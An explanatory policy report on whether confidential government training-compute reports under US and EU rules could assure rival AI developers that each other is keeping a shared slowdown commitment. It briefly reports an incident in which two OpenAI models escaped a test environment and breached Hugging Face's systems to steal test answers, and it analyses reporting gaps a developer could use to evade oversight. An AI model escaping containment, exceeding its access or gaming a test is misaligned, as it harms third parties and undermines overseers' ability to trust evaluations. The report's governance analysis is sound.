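# Whether governments' confidential training-compute reports could assure rival AI developers of each other's restraint

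## Why rival developers want proof of each other's restraint

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Some laws require, or once required, AI developers to report very large training runs to a government. Officials keep much of what these compute reports contain from the public and from competitors. A regulator that holds reports from several companies therefore knows something each company would like to know about the others. It might be able to tell one developer that another is keeping a safety promise the two have made to each other, without sharing the report itself. Whether it could do so in practice depends on what the reports contain, on secrecy and antitrust law, and on which government each developer answers to.

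Frontier developers, the companies that train models near the limit of current capability, want proof of each other's restraint because slowing down alone would put them at a disadvantage. Suppose two of them would both prefer a slower and safer pace. If only one slows down, the other goes on training, wins customers and may end up with the most capable model in the world. The careful company has then weakened its own position and gained little safety, because its less careful rival now sets the pace. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this situation to the prisoner's dilemma. In the strict version of that game, each side gains by racing whatever the other does, so proof of the other's restraint would change nothing. The developers describe a milder problem, because they say they would hold back if they knew that the others were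 holding back too.

In February 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, dropped its pledge never to train a system unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, justified the decision by saying that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" while competitors pressed ahead (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*). For rivals, the episode supports the claim that one company's restraint does not last if others don't share it, and it also shows how easily a company can withdraw a promise that nobody else can enforce.

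In a shared commitment, several developers each promise something, such as not starting a training run above a set size, on condition that the others keep the same promise. The commitment will probably hold only while the developers have mutual assurance, meaning that each has good enough evidence of the others' compliance to keep complying itself.

### Anthropic's offer and the reactions to it

Anthropic put its condition in writing on 4 June 2026, in *When AI builds itself* by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. Most of the piece is about recursive self-improvement, the point at which an AI system could design and develop its own successor without people. Favaro and Clark wrote that Anthropic had not reached that point, but that Claude already wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. They thought the world would benefit from having the option to slow AI development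 while institutions and safety research caught up.

The offer comes near the end: "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if systems existed that let developers check one another's conduct, and if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. "Expect" is weaker than "will", and the verification systems the offer depended on did not exist.

Favaro and Clark were more specific about the evidence they would want. Several well-funded developers, in more than one country, would have to stop under the same conditions. Each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped and that nobody was using the pause to get ahead in secret. They would also have to agree on what triggers a pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Anthropic considered this harder than verifying limits on missiles, because a training run is far easier to hide than a silo, the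 inputs have many other uses, and a developer that quietly continued could take the lead. It cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as a success, but warned that such regimes took decades to build. A single developer could pause immediately, but Anthropic thought this would do little more than change who is in the lead.

OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, took a different position on who should decide, saying that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone — must ultimately determine the rules", as quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*. MLex's *OpenAI says democratic governments need to determine AI safeguards* (2026) dates this position to 3 June, the day before Anthropic's essay appeared, although press reports presented it alongside Anthropic's offer as if it were a reply. OpenAI's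 *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed a federal framework that builds on state safety laws, with a stronger role for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body.

The two companies' positions were closer than this suggests. Four days after Anthropic's essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Built for broad benefit* (2026), which called for an international organization that could coordinate action among leading AI efforts, "including slowing frontier development when needed". Anthropic had written of developers verifying one another, while OpenAI wanted public authorities to set the terms. A regulator that vouched for each developer to the others would partly satisfy both companies.

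Others doubted that Anthropic meant it. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said he did not see "a genuine call to slow down". Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, wrote that the big companies were boarding a "hype train". Much of the suspicion came from the timing, because Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock market listing only days earlier, at a valuation close to $1 trillion. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, also remarked on the timing. Anthropic rejects an earlier accusation by David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, that it has a "regulatory capture agenda", meaning that it seeks rules that would hold back its rivals.

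Nobody outside the company can settle what its motives were, but they matter less if someone verifies the slowdown, since a developer that proposed a verified pause for selfish reasons would still have to pause. Verification does not answer the objection that a joint pause tends to keep competitors in their current order, which benefits whoever is ahead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) judged in September that Anthropic was winning. A company in second place may want proof of its rivals' restraint and still dislike the terms of a pause.

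### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of the competing developers issued a joint appeal, "Pacing the Frontier". A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an internal test environment and breached the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. "Pacing the Frontier" warned that automated AI research might outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. It also said that each company and each country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

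The signatories made one request, that the US government support joint work among countries on the "technical and governance tools" needed to deliberately set the pace of automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) reported experts' explanation that no company can credibly slow down alone, so the developers want neutral, government-backed guidance that can verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules at the same time.

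Senior signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; Pachocki of OpenAI; Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist; and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list that a GitHub user made on the first day, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of whom withheld their names. Of the total, 533 came from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total had passed 1,300 by 4 August, according to *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition* (2026), from Congressman Josh Gottheimer's office.

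*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Mowshowitz, reproduces a tally that puts the signatories at about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's, based on LinkedIn headcounts. Mowshowitz also noticed that SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's xAI, was missing. But OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement as companies, which matters more than the percentages.

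Some signatories had already considered the need for proof. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wanted more domestic transparency about frontier training, but said that solving an international race would also require coordination that the parties could verify. His colleague Geoff Penington expected antitrust problems. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, thought the statement was "softpedaling" and asked how oversight would solve the problem.

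By September the debate had moved from preparing for a slowdown to carrying one out. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that developers must improve their models more slowly. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed the essay within nine hours. Giansiracusa had said in June that Musk "would never slow down". Musk now wrote "Dario is right", though agreeing with an essay is not the same as idling a data center. Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Agreements among competitors carry legal risk, however. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026) reports that by 21 September the four companies faced an antitrust suit over the alleged slowdown.

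The autumn's proposals mostly relied on proof from outside government files. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, reports that legislators from California, New York and Illinois urged the companies to negotiate a pacing agreement that independent third parties would verify. Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, with badges, laptops and "ongoing, employee-like access". Anthropic committed to this at once and Altman promised to follow, according to the Associated Press report *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026). Such evaluators could see far more than a compute report contains. But the companies would have to set up that arrangement from scratch, whereas some governments already have legal powers to collect compute figures.

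### What training compute measures

Computer scientists count training compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. Developers train frontier models on large clusters of specialized chips that work together for weeks or months, and anyone who knows four numbers can estimate the total:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × fraction of peak achieved × seconds of training

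Peak speed is how fast a chip could run if it never had to wait for data. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, which is why the formula includes the third number.

Suppose a developer has 200,000 chips with a peak speed of 2×10^15 FLOP per second each, and achieves 40% of peak. The cluster delivers 200,000 × 2×10^15 × 0.4 = 1.6×10^20 FLOP per second. A training run of 10^27 FLOP then takes 6.25 million seconds, or about 72 days. The same cluster would pass 10^26 FLOP in about a week and 10^25 FLOP in about 17 hours. Both 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP serve as compute thresholds, above which a legal duty applies.

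The answer depends heavily on efficiency, the share of peak performance the chips achieve, which outsiders rarely know. At 30% of peak, the same run takes 96 days instead of 72. Even a competitor who had learned the number and type of chips and the 72-day duration, but not the efficiency, could calculate only an upper limit of 2.5×10^27 FLOP, two and a half times the true figure. If the developer had committed to staying at or below 10^27 FLOP, that competitor could not tell whether it had done so.

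Even so, compute is one of the more promising bases for a commitment because it can be measured, and a large training run needs many chips for a long time. A reliable figure shows that a large run took place and roughly how large it was, but it is hard to get one from outside. SiliconANGLE (2026) contrasts aircraft and nuclear enrichment plants, which inspectors can physically examine, with data centers, where outsiders can see little of what goes on. The chips that train a model can also run finished models for customers, so a busy data center is weak evidence of a training run.

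Compute alone does not show how capable a model is, because data and training methods matter too. Two developers can each use 10^27 FLOP and end up with quite different models. Software can also change how much a developer gets from the same hardware. In a test Anthropic describes, Claude Mythos Preview rewrote the code for training a small model so that it ran about 52 times faster, while the company's model from a year earlier achieved a speedup of about 3 times. The company cautions against reading this as a real-world training speedup, but it still indicates that gains from software are growing. A compute cap that seems strict may therefore become loose within a year.

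Training compute also does not show whether a model is safe. One of the two OpenAI models in the Hugging Face breach was an internal research prototype that the company never meant to release. A rival with a correct figure for its training compute would have known how big the run was, but not how the model would behave. The size of a single training run is also only a rough proxy for the speed of automated research, which is what worried the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier".

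### Publication, filing and certificate

Suppose several developers have promised not to start a training run above 10^27 FLOP this year, and the largest run at one of them used 6×10^26 FLOP.

If the company published the figure, its customers and every foreign government would see it along with its rivals. Anyone who could guess the length of the training run could estimate how much hardware the company had devoted to it, which companies tend to keep secret. Rivals would also have only the company's word that the figure was accurate.

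If a developer reports its training compute privately to a regulator, officials may be able to ask questions, demand records or punish a false statement, depending on the law. But its rivals learn nothing from the report, so they have the same reasons to race as before.

In a compliance certificate, the regulator would tell other developers that a company had kept its stated commitment, without sharing the underlying report. Rivals would learn that the company had stayed within 10^27 FLOP, but not that the true figure was 6×10^26, or which chips the company used and when. The certificate would be useful only if the regulator were confident that neither the reported run nor any unreported run had exceeded the limit.

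A legal duty to file reports does not by itself give a regulator the knowledge or permission to issue such a certificate. Could a regulator still use confidential reports to issue a certificate that a rival would trust enough to hold back its own next training run?

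## What the US federal government has been told about training runs

In 2024, the US Department of Commerce used a 1950 defense law to make AI developers answer questions about their largest training runs. The program lasted about a year, until President Trump revoked the order behind it in January 2025, and no mandatory federal program has replaced it. The program was a serious attempt to have several rival developers report to one federal office, and its rules show how much such an office could have known.

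### What Executive Order 14110 required

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to begin requiring reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or had shown that they intended to. These are large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security or public health, for example by making it much easier for a non-expert to build a biological weapon. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster also had to report it, even if they didn't train models themselves.

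The order left the exact technical conditions to Commerce but set temporary thresholds. These covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. They also covered any cluster that stood in a single data center, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second.

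A cluster at the reporting threshold would contain 50,000 chips that each peak at 2×10^15 FLOP per second. Running at 40% of peak, it would take about 29 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, the reporting threshold for ordinary models. Officials would thus have known about nearly every site where a company could train a reportable ordinary model within a month. The same cluster could finish a reportable biological run in about 42 minutes, so a list of large clusters would have been of little use for finding such runs.

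For each model, a company had to describe any current or planned training, including how it protected that training from sophisticated attackers. It had to report who owned and held the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and how it guarded them. It also had to submit the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. Until the government issued guidance on such tests, companies had to include whatever they had found about biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence operations and a model's ability to copy itself.

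That list does not include training compute. The order required companies to report the location and total computing power of a cluster, and information about "activities" for a training run. That wording allowed Commerce to request a FLOP figure but did not require it to. A report on a model would have indicated that a company had passed 10^26 FLOP or expected to. If several developers had promised to stay below 10^27, officials would have needed to ask for more information to check that they had.

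Section 4.2 also directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model with potential for cyberattacks. The cloud company would have had to identify the customer and report that the run existed, though not necessarily how large it was. No other provision in section 4.2 would have had someone other than the developer or the cluster's owner report a training run. Because this one covered only foreign customers, an American developer renting the same machines would have been the sole source of information about its own run.

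### The Defense Production Act and the survey of January 2024

The legal basis for the developers' reports was the Defense Production Act, which lets the president make sure that American industry can supply the country's defense. To administer the act, the president may demand reports and records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony. The act also covers studies of an industry's capabilities, and Commerce classified its questions about AI as such a study.

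On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. BIS administers export controls, but it also surveys industries that matter to the military. It treats the answers as confidential under the act.

BIS explained why it wanted the information in a proposed rule published in the Federal Register (2024) that September. Weapons makers and cybersecurity firms were starting to build AI into their products, so the government needed to know which models would be available, how reliable they were and how well companies protected them. BIS said it would use the information partly to decide whether the government should "stimulate development" of such models. It was also worried about accidents and foreign adversaries, but nothing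 in its explanation concerned helping companies to hold back. An official who used the answers to support a slowdown would have had a purpose quite different from the one BIS gave.

### The quarterly reports that BIS proposed

The survey was a single round of questions, but BIS's proposed rule of 11 September 2024 would have made reporting quarterly. On the 15th of January, April, July and October, a company would have had to email BIS if it was conducting a training run above 10^26 operations, was acquiring a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months.

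The company's first email would only have had to identify the activity. BIS would then have sent detailed questions on the subjects listed in the executive order and on anything else relevant to safety, reliability or national security. The company would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to resubmit an incomplete answer and seven days to respond to requests for clarification. BIS could easily have asked for an exact compute figure, along with the number of chips, the dates of the run and the efficiency, which officials could have used to check whether the figure was plausible. The proposal relied on written answers and set up no routine visits to data centers, although the underlying statute allows inspections.

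The requirement to report plans is important for a shared commitment because rivals want to know about a large run before it is over. But the schedule could have let a company finish a large run before having to report it. Suppose a company files on 15 April with no large run planned, changes its mind a week later, and on 1 May starts a 72-day run like the one in the earlier example. The run finishes on 12 July, three days before the company's next notice is due, and the answers to BIS's questions might not arrive until the middle of August. A company that wanted to deceive its rivals could have exploited this without filing anything false, as long as its plans really did change after it filed.

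BIS also made some choices that would have helped officials compare companies. It specified that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, which removes a possible factor of two between companies' figures. It raised the network speed in the definition of a cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the requirement that all the machines be in one data center. Dropping that requirement would have made it harder to avoid reporting a cluster by spreading it over neighboring buildings. BIS planned a separate survey for biological models.

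The part of the proposal closest to a promise of restraint was the "affirmation of no applicable activities". A company that had reported a large run or cluster, and then had nothing further to report, would have had to confirm this every quarter for seven quarters. After that, it could have stopped filing until it had something new to report. Each affirmation would in effect have told the government that the company was not training above 10^26 FLOP and did not intend to in the next six months. Rivals would have been very interested in that information, but it could only have helped verify a commitment set at the legal threshold. If developers had agreed to cap their runs at 10^27 FLOP, the affirmation would have been useless to them, because they could all have kept their promise while training well above the reporting threshold.

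The reporting duty would have applied to American citizens, permanent residents and companies (including their foreign branches), and to anyone located in the United States. A developer based and incorporated elsewhere would not have had to report.

### What companies filed, and what became of it

BIS said in its proposal that companies had completed the survey, but it did not name them or publish their answers. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. That range is strangely wide, given that BIS had sent out the mandatory survey more than seven months earlier. Either the answers had not established how many companies exceeded the thresholds, or BIS did not want to reveal the number.

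BIS also said that the 10^26 threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use" at the time. The answers were therefore probably more about plans, security and test results than about finished runs large enough to report. Even the complete 2024 files might contain few compute figures for finished frontier models.

The quarterly reports apparently never began. BIS took comments on its proposal until 11 October 2024, and AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as unfinished, based on a copy from mid-November. On 20 January 2025, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. This ended Commerce's instruction to collect the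 reports and removed the order that the proposed rule was meant to carry out. The revocation did not by itself change the Defense Production Act, so the legal power that BIS had relied on under that act survived it.

There appears to be no public account of what happened to the survey answers. BIS had described the information as "extremely sensitive" and, when it published the proposal, was still asking for advice on how to store it. If the answers survive, they are of little use for mutual assurance today, because they describe what companies were doing and planning in early 2024. A rival deciding whether to start a training run needs to know about this year's runs.

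### Voluntary testing under Executive Order 14409

Trump returned to the oversight of frontier models on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order is mainly about cybersecurity. It gave several departments 60 days to develop a classified set of tests of AI models' hacking ability and to design a voluntary framework for working with developers. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models".

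Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give officials access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. According to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), an earlier draft reportedly allowed up to 90 days. The White House withdrew that draft on 21 May after Trump reportedly worried that it would hinder American companies competing with Chinese models. The signed order expressly avoids creating any mandatory license or approval for new models.

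The order does not ask developers for their training compute and gives officials no power to demand it, though a developer might volunteer the figure or agree to provide it as part of the framework. Whether a model is covered depends on how it performs in the tests, so a small, efficiently trained model could be covered even if a much larger one was not.

The 30-day window also opens too late for checking a commitment about training, because by then the developer is preparing to share a finished model. A company that trains a model only for its own research may never have a reason to submit it. The internal prototype involved in OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face was such a model.

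The order directs the departments to share their assessments of models' hacking abilities with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate". This could mean only that each developer hears about its own model, but a broader reading might let officials tell one developer something about another's. Even then, the rival would learn how dangerous the model is, and could not infer from this that the model's developer had slowed down.

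### The FRONTIER Act

A bill in Congress would make federal oversight mandatory again. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026, H.R. 9925) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and displace several state laws on the same subject.

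Under the bill, a developer would have to add together the compute used for the original training run, later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other substantial changes to the model. It could not stay below the threshold by dividing the work into several runs on the same model. BIS's proposal had included these methods in its definition of training, but applied its threshold to "any AI model training run" without explaining whether a company had to add separate stages together.

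The Under Secretary could raise the threshold but not lower it, which is odd given how quickly software is improving. If developers learn to train equally dangerous models with a tenth of the compute, some of those models will fall outside the law, and covering them would require new legislation.

A developer's duties would depend on its size, measured over the preceding 36 months:

| Developer | Revenue and spending on AI development | Main duties |
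| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents, normally within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Also register, publish a safety framework, pay for a yearly audit and regularly report risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Also hire a licensed independent verification organization |

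A developer would have to calculate its training compute to know whether the law applied to it, but the bill imposes no general duty to report the result to the government. The registration statement lists the company's names, office addresses, major owners and contact people. The report that accompanies a new model covers matters such as the model's intended uses, its languages and the company's risk assessments, but it need not include training compute.

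The Under Secretary would publish a list of registered developers. A rival could infer that a company on the list had at some point started training a model above 10^26 FLOP and had spent at least $1 billion on AI, which the rival would certainly know already.

### Audits and verification organizations

The bill's audits come closer to what rivals want. A large developer would have to publish and comply with a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks. Each year an outside auditor with access to the company's records, staff and systems would report whether the company had substantially complied with it. The company would then publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report.

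Developers could probably use these audits to support a shared commitment. If each wrote into its framework that it would not train above 10^27 FLOP while certain safety problems remained unsolved, the auditor would have to check whether it had kept that commitment. Rivals could read the published result without seeing the compute figure, which the company could redact as a trade secret. While the commitment stayed in the framework, breaking it could cost the company up to $1 million a day.

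But the company could later remove the promise. The bill would let it change its framework and wait up to 30 days to publish a justification, so rivals might not learn of the change until a new run was well under way. Such a rule would have allowed Anthropic's decision in February to drop its own pledge, provided that the new framework met the government's minimum requirements. A 72-day training run could also start and finish between yearly audits.

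It is unclear how much of the audit the regulator would see. One provision gives the Under Secretary a redacted copy of the auditor's report, and redacted access on request. Another requires developers to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything they publish with redactions. A regulator that saw only the redacted version could tell rivals little beyond what they could read for themselves.

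For the largest developers, the Under Secretary would also license independent verification organizations. These would have to demonstrate their independence from the AI industry, although each developer would choose and hire its own. The organization would have access to unredacted material and report to the Under Secretary and the developer at least every six months. If it found that an earlier favorable conclusion no longer held, it would have to report that within seven days. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time and see the full reports and the evidence behind them.

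An organization with that access could find out how much compute a developer had used. Its job, however, would be to judge whether the developer's precautions were adequate, which the bill defines as making a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer could pass this test while training ever larger models, so a favorable report would not be evidence of a slowdown. The Under Secretary could fill part of this gap, since the bill allows regulations requiring more information, which could include training compute, in the report that a developer files after each assessment.

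It is hard to judge how far a rival should trust these organizations. An organization could lose its license if its plan turned out to be misleading or the models it approved proved unsafe. But the bill would protect licensed organizations from lawsuits over catastrophic harm caused by models they had assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct. An organization that was merely careless would therefore risk its license and reputation, but little money.

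### Emergency orders and the bill's prospects

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after a new finding. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and willful violators could go to prison for up to 10 years.

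The Secretary would have to publish final orders, subject to redactions, so rivals would learn that the government had told a named company to stop. They might not learn of a provisional order, which the Secretary would have to send to Congress but would not have to publish. An emergency order would also restrain only the company it named, because of specific dangers in that company's models, so it could not bring about the joint slowdown that Anthropic described.

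The bill has not become law. LegiScan's legislative tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), listed it in September as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of the AI bills approved by committees over the summer had reached the House floor. Congress could still amend the July text before any vote.

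Even if Congress passed the July text, the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the main regulations, and large developers would not have to register or undergo their first audit for at least a year. The verification organizations would start later still, because very large developers would have a year to hire one after the first organization was licensed and ready to take clients.

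## What developers must notify to the European Commission

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of large models to report an estimate, in FLOP, of the compute used to train them. The American programs left officials to decide whether to require such an estimate. The Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, began to apply on 2 August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces them through its AI Office.

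In 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems. The amendment seems to have left the notification procedure unchanged. The European Commission's *Article 52*, which gives the official text as of 27 July 2026, marks no passage of that article as amended.

### From training plan to notice

Article 51 of the Act defines a class of models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that is specific to the most advanced models. A model qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the law presumes this of any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can adjust that threshold as technology changes, whereas under the FRONTIER Act an American official could raise the US threshold but not lower it.

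Suppose a developer plans a run of 6×10^26 FLOP on the 200,000-chip cluster from the earlier example. The run will take about 43 days and pass the 10^25 FLOP threshold on the first day. Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will.

In practice the two weeks should start before the run does. Companies set chips aside for a large run well in advance, so the European Commission, in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), asks them to estimate the total compute before they begin pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. If the developer settles its plan on 30 April and starts on 1 May, the notice is due by 14 May, with about a month of training left. That timing is much better for mutual assurance than BIS's proposed quarterly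 schedule. A developer whose estimate falls below the threshold must keep tracking its compute and notify the Commission if the total is going to exceed the threshold.

The notice should give the estimated compute to two significant figures, here 6.0×10^26 FLOP, and describe how the developer calculated it. An official could compare that number with a promise to stay within 10^27 FLOP. The guidelines do not list the cluster's location or the dates of the run among the notice's contents, although officials would need such details to check the number against electricity use or chip purchases.

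The notified figure is also a forecast, and the guidelines don't explicitly require the developer to update it if the run grows. They treat everything a developer does to a model after pre-training begins as part of the same model's lifecycle. Suppose the developer follows its 6×10^26 FLOP run with an unplanned 5×10^26 FLOP of reinforcement learning over the next year. The model's total is now 1.1×10^27 FLOP, but the Commission may have only the original figure. Developers would therefore need to decide whether their promise covers single runs, which would permit this, or a model's total compute, which would not.

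Officials can ask for a newer compute figure. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers must keep up-to-date technical documentation covering, among other things, the computing resources and energy they used, and give it to the AI Office on request.

### How the Commission counts compute

The guidelines count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, with some exceptions:

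| Activity | Does it count? |
| --- | --- |
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic training data, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Training earlier models whose weights go into the new one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluations and red-team tests | No |
| Exploratory research that only teaches the staff how to train better | No |
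| Training a parent model for distillation | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning | No |

In distillation, a developer trains a new model, usually a smaller one, to imitate a parent model. A company could use 2×10^27 FLOP for a parent and 3×10^26 for the distilled model it sells. The notice for the distilled model would include the compute used to generate private training data with the parent, but not the 2×10^27 FLOP used to train the parent. The parent would need its own notice only if the Act covered it, which is doubtful if the company never released it.

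The exception for exploratory research matters too, because a developer could run thousands of experiments without adding anything to the figure it reports.

A developer may choose how to make its estimate. One method is the hardware formula given earlier. The other works from the design of the model. For many large language models, it is

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

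where the parameters are the model's weights and the tokens are the short pieces of text it trains on. A model with 2 trillion parameters and 50 trillion tokens comes to 6 × (2×10^12) × (5×10^13) = 6×10^26 FLOP. Officials who had the inputs for both methods could see whether the results agreed, but the developer only has to use one.

The estimate must, in the developer's best judgment, be accurate to within 30%. A report of 6.0×10^26 therefore allows for a true figure between 4.2×10^26 and 7.8×10^26, which is below a cap of 10^27. A report of 8.0×10^26 allows for up to 1.04×10^27, so it would not show that the developer had kept its promise. To show that, a developer would have to report about 7.6×10^26 or less, or give the Commission a more precise figure than the guidelines require.

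### Contesting the classification

A developer notifying the Commission may argue that its model does not pose systemic risks despite exceeding the threshold. The developer bears the burden of proof and must supply actual or forecast test results. The Commission also strongly advises including the number of parameters and training examples. The Commission will not accept the argument that the developer's own safety measures make the model harmless, because the developer must keep assessing and reducing the underlying risks regardless.

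The developer's duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. They end if the Commission accepts it, but the developer must notify again if the facts change substantially. Before rejecting the argument, the Commission must send the developer a draft decision and hear the developer's response.

The leading developers will seldom want to try this, because they would usually have to argue that their new model is not among the most advanced. The Commission may therefore receive the most detailed early information about the models that rivals care least about. Officials could calculate such a model's compute themselves from its parameters and training data.

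If a developer fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model as one with systemic risk and impose a fine. It can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists, if the model is as capable or influential as models above the threshold. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months. But the Commission can only designate models it knows about, and Article 52 requires only the developer to report a training run, not the cloud company that rents out the chips.

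### What the Code of Practice adds

Most of what the AI Office learns about safety comes through the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show they comply with the Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk.

Under the safety chapter, a developer gives the AI Office a framework describing its general approach to managing systemic risks, and a Model Report on each model. The framework must also identify who in the company is responsible for overseeing, managing and checking those risks, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026).

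The Model Report is more useful for judging a developer's pace. According to Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, the report must describe how the company uses the model, including to develop other models. It must also give a "high-level description" of the techniques and assets the company intends to use to develop the model further over the next six months. The AI Office could therefore learn that a company plans to have its AI improve the next version, which a compute figure would not reveal. But a high-level description need not include the amount of compute.

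The Code also contains something close to a promise of restraint. Signatories agree to proceed with a model's development, release or use only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. Several rivals have made this same conditional promise to the same regulator. But each company makes the initial judgment about its own risks, and one that finds them acceptable can train as fast as it likes.

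Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes "most of the relevant providers" as signatories. A developer that does not sign must still notify the Commission of its models and show by other means that it complies, and the Commission has warned that non-signatories may receive more requests for information.

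### Models kept for internal use

A developer that wanted to break a shared commitment secretly would train a model and keep it inside the company. It is unsettled whether the developer would have to notify the Commission, and an American company that kept the model out of Europe could probably avoid notifying it.

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Article 2(8) separately excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or enters service. In the Commission's FAQ, the duty to notify likewise concerns models "to be placed on the EU market". Zhang Ying's legal commentary *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (Huxiu, 2026) argues that these provisions leave a gap, and that they did not cover the models involved in OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face because those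 models were still in internal testing.

The case for a duty to notify is that a company can legally place a model on the market without selling access to it. The guidelines count internal use as placing a model on the market if the use is essential for providing a product or service to others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. A model that writes most of a company's code might well qualify. The Act's preamble exempts purely internal uses that meet neither condition, but the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that this exemption does not extend to models with systemic risk.

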